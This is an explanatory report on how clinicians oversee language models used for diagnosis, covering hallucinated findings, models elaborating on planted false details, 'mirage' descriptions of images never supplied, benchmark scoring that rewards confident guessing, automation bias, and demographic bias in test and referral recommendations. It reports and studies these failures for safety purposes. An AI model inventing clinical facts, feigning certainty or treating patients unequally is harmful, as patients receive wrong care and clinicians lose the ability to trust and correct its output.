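# Clinicians and generative AI in diagnosis: can human oversight contain bias and hallucination?

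## What does it mean for a clinician to oversee a language model?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Doctors, nurses and physician assistants now use these models to suggest diagnoses, plan tests, summarise records and draft messages to patients. The models make mistakes, often in confident, well-written sentences. The usual safeguard is clinician review, in which a clinician checks each output before it affects a patient's care. Oversight includes clinician review, automatic filters, monitoring across many cases, and the rules that hospitals, professional bodies and governments set.

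Suppose a clinician in a primary-care clinic sees a two-year-old with two days of vomiting and diarrhoea. She enters the age, temperature and symptoms into a language model and requests a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings. The model returns a sensible list with viral gastroenteritis at the top, but its justification states that the child has no signs of dehydration, although she entered nothing about dehydration. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a real error of this kind, which reviewers found in a model's output from Kenyan clinics. The patient's note did not mention hydration.

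Researchers call output like this a hallucination because it is stated as fact but is false or has no support in the patient's record or the medical evidence. The line about dehydration counts as one even if the child is well hydrated, because nobody had checked. The clinician can examine the child again, delete the line, or disregard the whole list in case its ranking depended on the line. She can also overlook the line, which could then enter the record as a finding that no one made, even though dehydration is the main danger in this illness.

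### Why a fluent answer carries no mark of its truth

Developers train a language model on an enormous collection of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. Further training on good sample answers and people's ratings makes the output more useful and more often correct.

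In use, the program takes all the text so far, meaning the clinician's question, any attached records and whatever it has already written of the answer. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small steps:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × P(token 3 | question, tokens 1 and 2) × …

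Each factor measures how well a token fits the text before it, not whether the finished sentence is true of the child in the room. "No signs of dehydration" is a stock phrase in notes about children with diarrhoea, so it is a likely continuation whether or not anyone has checked. The model produces correct and invented findings through the same computation, in the same grammar and tone. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls the physician's exposure to such plausible errors a "fluency trap". The probabilities contain some information about the model's uncertainty, which researchers try to extract, but the answer on the clinician's screen ordinarily shows none of it.

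Some products add a search step. According to the review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, OpenEvidence, an American platform for clinical questions, first retrieves passages from curated medical sources and adds them to the model's input, then produces an answer with citations. The clinician can check the answer against the cited sources, but the model still generates the sentences connecting the citations token by token. It generates any explanation of its advice the same way, so Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, warns physicians against treating that explanation as a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

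A program that reads mammograms is much simpler to supervise than a language model. It takes an X-ray of the breast and returns a flag or a score for suspected cancer. Its makers can test it on past images from women whose eventual diagnosis they know and count how often it was right. If 100 out of 1,000 women had cancer and the program flagged 85 of them, its sensitivity is 85%. If it cleared 810 of the 900 women without cancer, its specificity is 90%. A hospital that buys the program then knows roughly how many missed cancers and false alarms to expect, and the radiologist knows how much to trust a flag.

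The differential diagnosis for the two-year-old has no such number. It contains perhaps a dozen separate claims, any of which can be wrong, and slightly rewording the request can change them. Researchers can measure a named model's error rate on a defined task, but a clinician can't infer much from an error rate for discharge summaries about how far to trust a list of diagnoses.

Whoever supervises a single-task device starts with an estimate of its error rate, while a clinician who puts an open question to a language model usually does not. That estimate has limits, however. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) point out in *From model failure to system harm* that sensitivity and specificity describe performance under defined conditions and leave out what happens afterwards. A colleague may catch a false alarm before it has any consequences, or it may lead to a biopsy. The figures can also go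 out of date. They cite a prediction model in the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives increased over time.

### Who uses these tools, and in what form

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, found that 72% of the 1,342 US doctors who answered the question on use had at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Summaries of research and standards of care were the most common use, at 39%. Some 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 19% to draft replies to patients, and 17% for help with diagnosis. The figures are self-reported and cover AI of every kind, so the share who use language models specifically may be lower.

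Usage logs from OpenEvidence show 355 active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, an account of a study published in *JAMA* in October 2026. Diagnosis made up 13.9% of physicians' queries. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, as TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes. About 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics. Clinicians often turn to the model on the topics they know least about, where they are also least able to spot an error.

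How many errors a clinician can catch depends on how the clinician and the model work together. In the loosest arrangement, the clinician uses the model as a reference tool. Sun and Sun (2026), in *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To*, followed a senior general practitioner in Shenzhen for three months as he used an assistant in his hospital's office software, which by his account ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek. When a patient complained of fatigue after taking the antibiotic moxifloxacin, the doctor asked the assistant whether fatigue was a known side effect. A clinician who uses a model this way sees an answer to a narrow question, sometimes with references, before making any decisions about the patient.

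When the model gives a second opinion, the clinician enters the details of a case and gets back a ranked list of diagnoses or a proposed plan, with reasons. She can reorder the list, reject it or order a test the model didn't suggest. She can compare the model's answer with her own view only if she formed one beforehand.

A model that drafts notes and messages gives the clinician a finished text, which she can edit freely until she signs or sends it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a move from decision-maker to reviewer, with the clinician as "the final filter". AHRQ also notes that people remember what they have written better than what they have read, so a clinician who leaves note-writing to software may recall less about the patient, which would make it harder to notice what a draft leaves out.

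In another form of oversight, the model interviews the patient and the clinician signs off the plan. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called g-AMIE, which was built at Google and tested with actors who played patients in text chats. The model takes the history, forms a provisional differential diagnosis, asks more questions to distinguish between the possible conditions, and ends with a summary that the patient can correct. A second component screens every reply and removes individual medical advice, defined as any diagnosis or recommendation for tests or treatment specific to that patient. The system then writes a structured note and a draft message to the patient.

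The supervising physician later opens all this on a single screen, which shows the transcript, note and message side by side. She can edit the note and the draft message, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation, but she cannot change the interview. If the interview did not cover chest pain, she can get that information only through a new conversation.

One of the notes that Vedadi and colleagues reproduce illustrates an omission, meaning that a clinically relevant fact is missing from the output. The note set out the patient's next steps without mentioning that the patient might need to be admitted to hospital. Nothing in the text signals an omission, so the reviewer has to supply the missing fact from her own knowledge.

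In the last form of oversight, the system acts alone within limits. g-AMIE already does this when it interviews patients, since no clinician watches live and it is barred from giving individual advice. A system with more freedom might handle minor complaints from start to finish and pass the rest to a doctor, who would see those cases and perhaps a log of the others. She could tighten the limits for future patients but could not take back an answer that a patient had already acted on.

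### What a review consists of

When a clinician sees the output in time, she has to notice that something may be wrong, check it against the record or the literature, decide what to do, and make the correction.

Another of the Shenzhen doctor's cases shows how much work this can be. The assistant ranked antiphospholipid syndrome, a clotting disorder, above acute transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, as the explanation for a hospital patient's illness. After the doctor uploaded more records, it justified its answer with a precise MRI finding, "T2 hyperintensity at T12-L1". He did not recall that phrase from the radiology reports and assumed the assistant had invented it. He searched the file and found similar wording in a neurologist's consultation note, which the assistant had not identified as its source. He still had to decide how much weight to give a consultation note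 beside a formal radiology report. A team discussion and outside specialists eventually supported myelitis, and the patient received corticosteroids.

Sun and Sun observe that this kind of checking takes time and shifts the doctor's effort from clinical reasoning to auditing sources. They studied only one experienced doctor and one assistant, so their study cannot show how often this happens, but it does show a weakness in the review. The doctor began searching only because the phrase clashed with his memory of the reports. If the assistant had inferred a finding that he half expected, he would have had little reason to look. Sun and Sun regard that mistake, taking a model's guess for a documented fact, as the more dangerous one.

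*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) reports a small survey in which 51 respondents (85%) cross-checked doubtful output against other sources and 12 consulted colleagues or experts. These answers concern only errors that respondents had already spotted. To count the errors that nobody suspects, researchers have to plant some and see who finds them.

Some claims take more effort to check than others. The clinician with the two-year-old can check for dehydration by looking at the child. Advice that rests on published research takes longer to check, and Ashoo separates the questions of whether the source exists and contains the claim, whether the model read it correctly, and whether the conclusion suits this patient. Suppose a model recommends a blood thinner for a woman of 84 who fell twice last month, and cites a trial. Finding the trial takes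 a minute, but reading it closely enough to learn that it excluded people with severe kidney disease takes much longer. Even if the model read the trial correctly, the clinician still has to decide whether a drug that helped the average participant is right for her.

A recommendation can be wrong even when every citation is genuine. Ashoo therefore asks why physicians should use the model if they must rebuild the whole argument to trust the answer. This objection is strong for advice that combines many studies, but weaker when checking the answer takes less work than the original search. For example, when the Shenzhen assistant described the same drug as both "not recommended" and "generally safe" for a teenager with an inherited enzyme deficiency, the doctor could check a trusted drug reference.

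Clinicians who decide whether to follow a model's advice risk automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. In a randomised trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, physicians worked through fictional cases with optional advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and those whose advice contained planted errors reasoned worse. AHRQ notes that time pressure and heavy workload make automation bias stronger. It also describes automation complacency, a related effect in which people monitor a system less carefully because it is rarely wrong. Clinicians could therefore check a model's output less carefully as the model becomes more accurate.

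A doctor who rejects all of a model's advice also loses the good advice. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The Shenzhen doctor did both. He used the answer about moxifloxacin, which matched the drug's known side effects, and did not treat the assistant's ranking as decisive in the spinal case.

Drawing on recent work about oversight, Sebin and Karaman Sebin list four things a clinician needs to oversee a language model: the knowledge to judge its output, enough free attention to think about it, the authority to overrule it and a real opportunity to intervene. A surgeon with a question about psychiatric drugs may lack the knowledge, and a family doctor with a full waiting room may lack the attention, but the US Federation of State Medical Boards would hold either accountable for any harm.

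Bias is even harder to catch this way. Bias here means a systematic difference in output between patient groups that no clinical difference justifies. Sebin and Karaman Sebin give the example of an older type of algorithm, not a language model, that used health care spending as a stand-in for medical need and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. A doctor treating one such patient would have seen a single plausible score. Researchers found the error only by comparing many patients' scores with how sick those patients were.

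## How and how often do language models invent clinical facts?

Language models can invent findings, such as "no signs of dehydration" in the Kenyan case, because they are trained to produce likely text. The way developers score the models makes such inventions more common, as do omissions and false statements in clinicians' questions.

### Why models fill gaps with false statements

Text prediction works well for facts that appear often in the training text. Many documents describe amoxicillin as a penicillin, so the correct continuation is also by far the most likely one. The dose of a rarely used drug for a child with kidney failure may appear only a handful of times, so several numbers will fit the sentence about equally well. Respan's *Clinical AI Hallucination* (2026), a guide from a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems, lists rare diseases, unusual drug interactions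 and children's doses among the areas where models are weak. Guidelines also change every year, but a model's training text stops at a fixed date, so a model can present a 2023 cancer guideline as current in 2026.

A model could avoid many of these errors by answering "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage that answer. Respan summarises an argument that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI made in 2025. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose the model's best guess at a dose has a probability p of being right. The expected scores are:

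Guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

If wrong answers lose no points, a guess with probability p of being right scores better on average than a blank answer, even if p is only 5%. A test could change this by deducting c points for each wrong answer. The expected score for a guess would then be p − (1 − p) × c, which is above zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a deduction of three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

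Respan gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One model declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. A more cautious model declined 52%, so it cannot have got more than 48% wrong. A ranking that counts only right answers ignores the errors the cautious model avoided. Those errors matter in a clinic because a doctor who gets "I don't know" will check a drug reference, while one who gets a confident wrong dose may not.

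Clinicians also leave out information, such as drugs and past illnesses, when they type a short prompt between appointments. In 2023, *AI chatbots not yet ready for clinical use* warned that missing information makes hallucination worse, while ChatGPT's answers sound just as confident. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images. Between December 2024 and March 2025, seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, read each image twice, once on its own and once with the patient's age, sex and complaint. Radiologists found invented findings in 1,026 of 1,260 readings without this context (81.4%) and in 849 of 1,260 with it (67.4%). The prompts with context also asked which finding had led to the diagnosis, so context may not explain the whole difference.

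A question can also contain false information. Danielle Bitterman, a researcher at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, says in the group's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* that general-purpose models tend to put helpfulness before critical thinking. If a clinician asks how to treat a disease that does not exist, a model may offer a treatment plan because it sounds helpful. Her team found that further training on suitable examples improved the models' responses to illogical requests.

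A false statement may come from software other than the language model. Many note-writing products first convert a recorded consultation to text and then pass the text to a language model. Respan cites research on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, that found 187 fabrications in about 13,000 clear audio snippets, including a drug class called "hyperactivated antibiotics". A language model that receives only the transcript cannot check it against the recording.

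### What kinds of error a reviewer has to find

The line about dehydration is an invented fact, and a clinician can expose it by looking for its source. Other errors need different checks.

A model may misread a record that contains the right information. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined summaries of reports on mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure in which a doctor removes a clot from a brain artery. Hallucination rates were 23–25% across four models. Of the errors, 44.7% named the wrong side of the body and another 30.7% misidentified the reopened vessel. One summary described a successful procedure as unsuccessful. A reviewer can catch all of these errors by checking the original report.

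A model can also reason wrongly from correct facts. For example, it might attribute a rash recorded on Monday to an antibiotic started on Tuesday. A reviewer who only checks each fact against the chart will find nothing wrong. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and had physicians examine answers about published case reports. The tasks included putting events in order, interpreting laboratory results and suggesting a diagnosis. Faulty reasoning caused 64–72% of the hallucinations that remained.

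In the same study, general-purpose models gave answers free of hallucination 76.6% of the time, against 51.3% for models with specialised medical training. The specialised models also differed in age and size, so medical training may not have caused the gap. Still, a hospital shouldn't take the word "medical" in a product's description as evidence that it invents fewer facts.

False citations are easier to catch, at least when the source does not exist, because a search for the title would expose them. The 2024 review *Understanding and training for the impact of large language models* lists completely fabricated scientific papers among the known hallucinations. Respan describes a patient who brought a ChatGPT report to a neuropsychological assessment. The report linked tinnitus to cognitive decline and supported the claim with made-up references.

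Readers can't see omissions in a summary's text, but they may be more common in some parts than in others. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* (2024) compared summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the original notes from 100 emergency visits. Reviewers in the study recorded inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions separately, and their results suggest that different types of error occur in different parts of the summary. Knowing where each type tends to occur could help a clinician who is short of time decide which parts to check.

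### What happens when the question contains a false detail

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) at Mount Sinai, a hospital system and medical school in New York, tested how readily models build on a false statement. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, they wrote 300 vignettes (written patient cases), each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. They counted a hallucination if a model elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining what the fictitious test result meant.

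The six models did this in 50–82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The researchers then added a warning to the prompt, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes as a one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate. The average rate across all models fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate, the lowest of the six, fell from 53% to 23%.

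The researchers also tried a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. The change made no significant difference, so the false elaboration was apparently the most likely continuation rather than a result of chance. Asking the same question twice at a low temperature would therefore tend to produce the same false explanation, and a clinician might mistake the repetition for confirmation.

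Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?*, which is mainly a study of bias (later published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, according to Respan). GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a warning in the prompt, the rates fell to 7.67% for GPT-5 and 23% for GPT-4o. Which model does better therefore depends on the warning, which the clinician may never see because the company that builds the product usually writes it.

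A warning might also lead a model to treat a genuine but unusual finding as doubtful. A test that scores only the model's response to the planted detail would not detect this. A hospital that adds such a warning would want to know how often the model then questions true findings.

Models also accept false details planted in real documents. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested nine models with more than a million prompts. The researchers added one false recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. They also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short clinical scenarios, and varied the wording from neutral to emotional or leading. One altered summary recommended cold milk to soothe the symptoms of patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet, and several models treated this as ordinary advice.

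Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes that these models are influenced more by how a claim is written than by whether it is correct. This is worrying for clinicians because medical records are already written in the style that makes a false statement persuasive, and a wrong diagnosis copied from an old note looks like every other line in the chart.

None of these figures gives the rate at which a clinician will meet hallucinations in ordinary work, because the researchers put a false detail into every case. To estimate the everyday rate of this one kind of error, a hospital would also need to know how often its own questions and records contain false details:

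P(adopted falsehood) = P(false detail in the input) × P(model adopts it | false detail in the input)

The tests measure only how often a model adopts a false detail already in its input. If, for illustration, 2% of real inputs contained a comparable false detail and the model adopted 65% of them, 1.3% of outputs would contain a false statement. Real mistakes also differ from planted ones. A chart is more likely to contain the wrong dose of a real drug than an invented disease, and a model may handle the two differently. The tests are therefore better suited to comparing prompts and models than to predicting how many errors will reach a clinic.

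### Descriptions of images that the model never received

Many current models accept images as well as text, and an absent image is an extreme case of missing context. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the absent image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time, when they should have pointed out that it was missing. When the researchers added instructions that testers commonly use, most models described absent images this way 90–100% of the time.

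The researchers call such a description a mirage. It is a hallucination in the broader sense, but they distinguish the two because in a mirage the model invents the whole input and not just a detail. The invented diagnoses also lean towards disease. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of missing image, including an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and a photograph of skin. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but diseases together outnumbered them. Heart attack, melanoma and other cancers came up often.

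If a photograph of a mole fails to upload, the clinician may receive a confident report of melanoma instead of an error message. A dermatologist seeing the patient in person can check the report against the skin, but a doctor signing off a queue of reports remotely is less likely to notice the error.

Asadi and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in training. Developers show the model an image, a question and the right answer, and expect it to learn to use the image. But a model with a vast store of text can often reach the answer from the question alone, and nothing in the training forces it to use the image. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and did not test it directly. Their study was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate* reported on it.

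Models may use the same shortcut even when they are given the image. When the researchers removed the images from six standard tests of image understanding, four models kept on average 70–80% of their usual scores, and medical tests were among the easiest to answer without images. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model could evidently infer many answers from the wording of the questions, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model examines the scan.

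Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, but nobody can tell from a single answer whether a model has used one. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a follow-up study, makes the same point and infers whether a model used the image by comparing its answers with and without it. A clinician ordinarily sees only one of those answers.

A clinician can't rely on a finding's plausibility either. In the German radiology study, von der Stück and colleagues asked radiologists whether the findings a model described would fit its diagnosis, regardless of whether they were present. The radiologists said yes in 95.6% of cases for Gemini 2.0, yet the model hallucinated in 51.7% of its readings. Clinical context raised the seven models' diagnostic accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0%. But their explanations often relied on the patient's symptoms and not on the image, so a radiologist who wants a second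 reading of the scan may instead get a guess based on the referral letter.

### Why there is no single hallucination rate

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest widely cited rate. Most of the team worked at Tortus AI, a London company that makes note-writing software. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of model-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them, and an omission rate of 3.45%. According to Respan, the clinicians rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. A fifth of the hallucinations were in the plan, the part of the note that sets out tests and treatment.

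A rate of 1.47% sounds reassuring, but it counts sentences, and a clinician signs whole notes. If errors struck sentences independently, the share of notes with at least one hallucination would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^n, where n is the number of sentences in the note

If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors occur independently, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one, and about 18% would contain a major one. Real errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so more notes would be free of errors and others would contain several. Still, the same software could fairly be described as hallucinating in 1.47% of sentences or in about a third of notes.

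A model's hallucination rate depends as much on the task as on the unit. OpenAI put GPT-5's rate on medical questions at 1.6%, against 15.8% for GPT-4o, according to ICT&Health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?*. Yet GPT-5 does worse than GPT-4o on the planted-detail test without a warning. When other researchers gave GPT-5 medical scans, it invented at least one finding in 60% of the examinations, compared with 46.8% for the older GPT-4V, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* reports. Even a single rate for medical scans is too broad, because GPT-5's was 26.4% for X-rays and 73.8% for CT.

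| Study | Model and date | Task | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Tortus note-writing software, 2025 | Write notes of consultations | Sentence | 1.47% hallucinated; 3.45% omission rate |
| Kim and colleagues | 11 models, 2025 | Medical hallucination tests | Answer | Free of hallucination: 76.6% for general models, 51.3% for medical models |
| ICT&Health, citing OpenAI | GPT-5, 2025 | Answer health questions | Answer | 1.6% |
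| Omar, Sorin and colleagues | Six models, 2025 | Vignettes with a planted false detail | Case | 66% on average; 44% with a warning |
| Omar, Agbareia and colleagues | GPT-5, 2025 | Vignettes with a planted false detail | Case | 65%; 7.67% with a warning |
| AuntMinnieEurope | GPT-5 | Interpret X-ray, CT and ultrasound | Examination | 60% |
| von der Stück and colleagues | Seven models, December 2024 to March 2025 | Diagnose from a single image | Reading of one image | 74.4% |
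| Asadi and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others, March 2026 | Questions about an absent image | Question | Over 60% on average |

The figures in the last column don't support a ranking of the models because they measure different things, and several come from tests designed to provoke errors. Even within medical summarisation, published rates run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. Advice on treatment can be much less reliable than a routine note. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, single models recommending emergency stroke treatment had mean rates of 33.6% for hallucination and 38.5% for omission.

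Many studies don't count hallucinations. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reviewed 11 studies, only two of which reported hallucination or error rates. One of the two reported no fabricated answers to 60 questions from caregivers. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since a model that fabricates 5% of its answers still has about a 5% chance of answering 60 questions without fabricating anything (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046).

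All the named models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates do not describe the models clinicians can use in late 2026. Some newer models have results on other measures. Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, put 100 questions from physicians to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All three gave better answers than two specialised medical tools, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI test built from clinicians' tasks, Respan lists scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, against 43.7 for unaided physicians. These scores combine correctness with qualities such as completeness and clarity, so a model can score highly with mostly correct answers and still invent a clinical fact, such as a potassium level, in one of them.

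## How does bias enter the recommendations, and can a reviewer see it?

A clinician can check an invented potassium level against the laboratory report, but a biased recommendation may contain no false statement to check. Suppose a model advises a CT scan for a wealthy patient with abdominal pain and only blood tests for a poor patient with the same pain. A doctor could defend either recommendation on its own, so the bias shows only when the two are compared.

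### How unequal treatment gets into a model

Models learn from text about how doctors have treated patients, including patients they treated badly. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a US study of 808 women who were eligible for statins, which lower cholesterol. Black women were less likely to report taking one, with an odds ratio of 0.53 (1 would mean no difference). A model trained on records like these would learn that Black women are less likely to have a statin on their drug lists, but nothing in the records would identify this as undertreatment.

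Pain relief may be another example. In 2023, *AI chatbots not yet ready for clinical use* compared how ChatGPT and Foresight, a model trained on hospital records, responded to a white and a Black patient with chest pain. Both models suggested weaker pain relief for the Black patient, and the article notes that doctors have prescribed pain relief unequally in the past. Foresight also suggested cocaine use as a cause of the pain, but only for the white patient. One scenario can't establish the source of either difference, but the cocaine suggestion probably reflects the patients in Foresight's training records.

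Models also pick up stereotypes from text that has nothing to do with medicine. *Understanding and training for the impact of large language models* cites an older text model that predicted a belligerent white patient would go to "hospital" and a belligerent African American patient to "prison". Other stereotypes come from medicine itself. *Same child, different risk* summarises a 2023 study by Omiye and colleagues, in which four commercial models repeated debunked medical claims about race.

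A model may also have been trained on too little text about some groups. If most descriptions of a rash mention redness on pale skin, the model has less information for recognizing the same rash when it looks purple or brown on dark skin. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) name limited data as a likely cause of unequal recommendations, although their experiment did not measure its effect.

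These learned associations can affect an answer when the prompt mentions the patient's identity. *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* tested this with invented sentences about topics like patients' jobs, transport and social support. ChatGPT labelled each sentence by topic, once as written and once with the patient's race or gender added. The label changed in 21.5% of the pairs, although the added words had no bearing on the topic. A smaller model the researchers had trained for the task changed its label in 14.3%.

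Deleting the patient's identity from every prompt would not solve the problem. Other details, such as first language or type of insurance, can suggest that identity, and the model sometimes needs it.

### When a difference between patients is justified

A model that receives a case of sudden lower abdominal pain should consider ectopic pregnancy if the patient is a woman of 25 and leave it out if the patient is a man. Age, sex and ancestry can all change how likely a disease is before anyone examines the patient. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows where this information belongs:

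odds of the disease after the findings = odds before the findings × strength of the findings

Different advice for a patient's group can be justified if good evidence shows that the disease is more common in that group or that a drug works differently in it. The effect must also be large enough to change what a doctor should do. Income may affect whether a patient can pay for a CT scan, but it isn't evidence of whether the patient's pain warrants one.

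A test for bias can penalize appropriate clinical reasoning. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost points on a bias score because it mentioned a patient's African descent when it suggested collapsing focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a kidney disease. The researchers judged both the reasoning and the diagnosis clinically appropriate and attributed the lost points to the scoring method, which required complete neutrality. A model that earned full marks by ignoring ancestry could have given this patient worse advice.

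Guidelines sometimes disagree about whether a difference is justified. The American Cancer Society, for example, has advised Black men to discuss prostate cancer screening with a doctor from age 45, whereas the US Preventive Services Task Force set no separate age for them in its 2018 recommendation. A model that raises screening with a 46-year-old Black man but not with a white man of the same age follows the first guideline but not the second.

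No single body settles such disagreements for language models. Specialist societies and national agencies write the guidelines, and a hospital can choose which ones its staff and software should follow. The clinician and patient decide the individual case, within the limits of anti-discrimination law. If the hospital makes no choice, the model's answer depends on its training and the vendor's instructions, and the clinician may not know which guideline it reflects. Researchers who measure bias must also choose a standard before they can call a difference unjustified.

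### How researchers isolate the effect of identity

Real patients from different groups also differ in age, illness and much else, so a gap in their care has many possible causes. A counterfactual test removes those other causes. The researcher submits the same case several times and changes only the patient's identity. Any consistent difference in the answers must then come from the identity label:

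effect of a label = rate of a recommendation with the label − rate without any label

In a 2024 preprint, Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai ran a test of this kind with 500 emergency department vignettes. The model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the vignettes, and two physicians checked 200 of them. Each vignette had an unlabelled version and 23 versions with labels such as "Black", "high-income" or "unhoused" (homeless). Nine other models, including GPT-4o, answered four questions about each version: how urgent the case was, which tests the patient needed, whether to admit the patient, and whether to arrange a mental health assessment. They gave 432,000 answers in total.

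*Nature Medicine* published a larger version of the study in April 2025. It again tested nine models, but used 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds, producing more than 1.7 million outputs, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* reports that half the cases were real and half synthetic. The researchers also compared the models' answers with a physician baseline.

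Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation for cases labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ more often than the baselines did. The effect on triage was small in the preprint, where labels such as "Black", "unhoused" and "transgender woman" raised the share of urgent ratings by less than two percentage points. When the researchers analysed each of the nine models separately, only two showed a significant difference.

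The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and often limited low- and middle-income patients to basic tests or none. In the preprint, recommendations from one model, Qwen-2-72B, scored 7.4% higher on the testing scale for high-income patients than for patients without a label.

The largest gaps were in mental health referrals. In the published study, the models recommended a mental health assessment for 74% of cases labelled "unhoused", 77% of those labelled white and unhoused, and 80% of those labelled Black and unhoused. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended assessments six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. Some labels reduced recommendations. In the preprint, the small model Phi-3.5-mini-instruct recommended fewer assessments for Arab patients than for unlabelled ones.

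Extra psychiatric referrals could make care worse. A homeless man with chest pain could wait longer for heart tests while a psychiatrist sees him, and the referral could encourage staff to blame his symptoms on his mental state. According to the published abstract, neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported differences of this size, though a doctor might defend some of the extra referrals because mental illness is more common among homeless people.

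UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that instructions in the prompt reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. Omar and colleagues found no improvement when they repeated the test on the newer GPT-5.

Bias varies between models and between tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen rated women's need for pain medication lower and proposed transfers more often for uninsured patients. Baichuan was the most likely of the three to leave ethnic minorities out of cases it wrote for medical students. A hospital can't assume that an audit of one model on one task applies to other models or tasks.

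Chance can also look like bias, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* gave 19 vignettes to ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard in May 2023. In one vignette, one chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for every group except Hispanic men, while the other omitted it for Hispanic men, Hispanic women and Black women. The researchers kept only the first response to each version of a vignette, so some of these differences may have been random.

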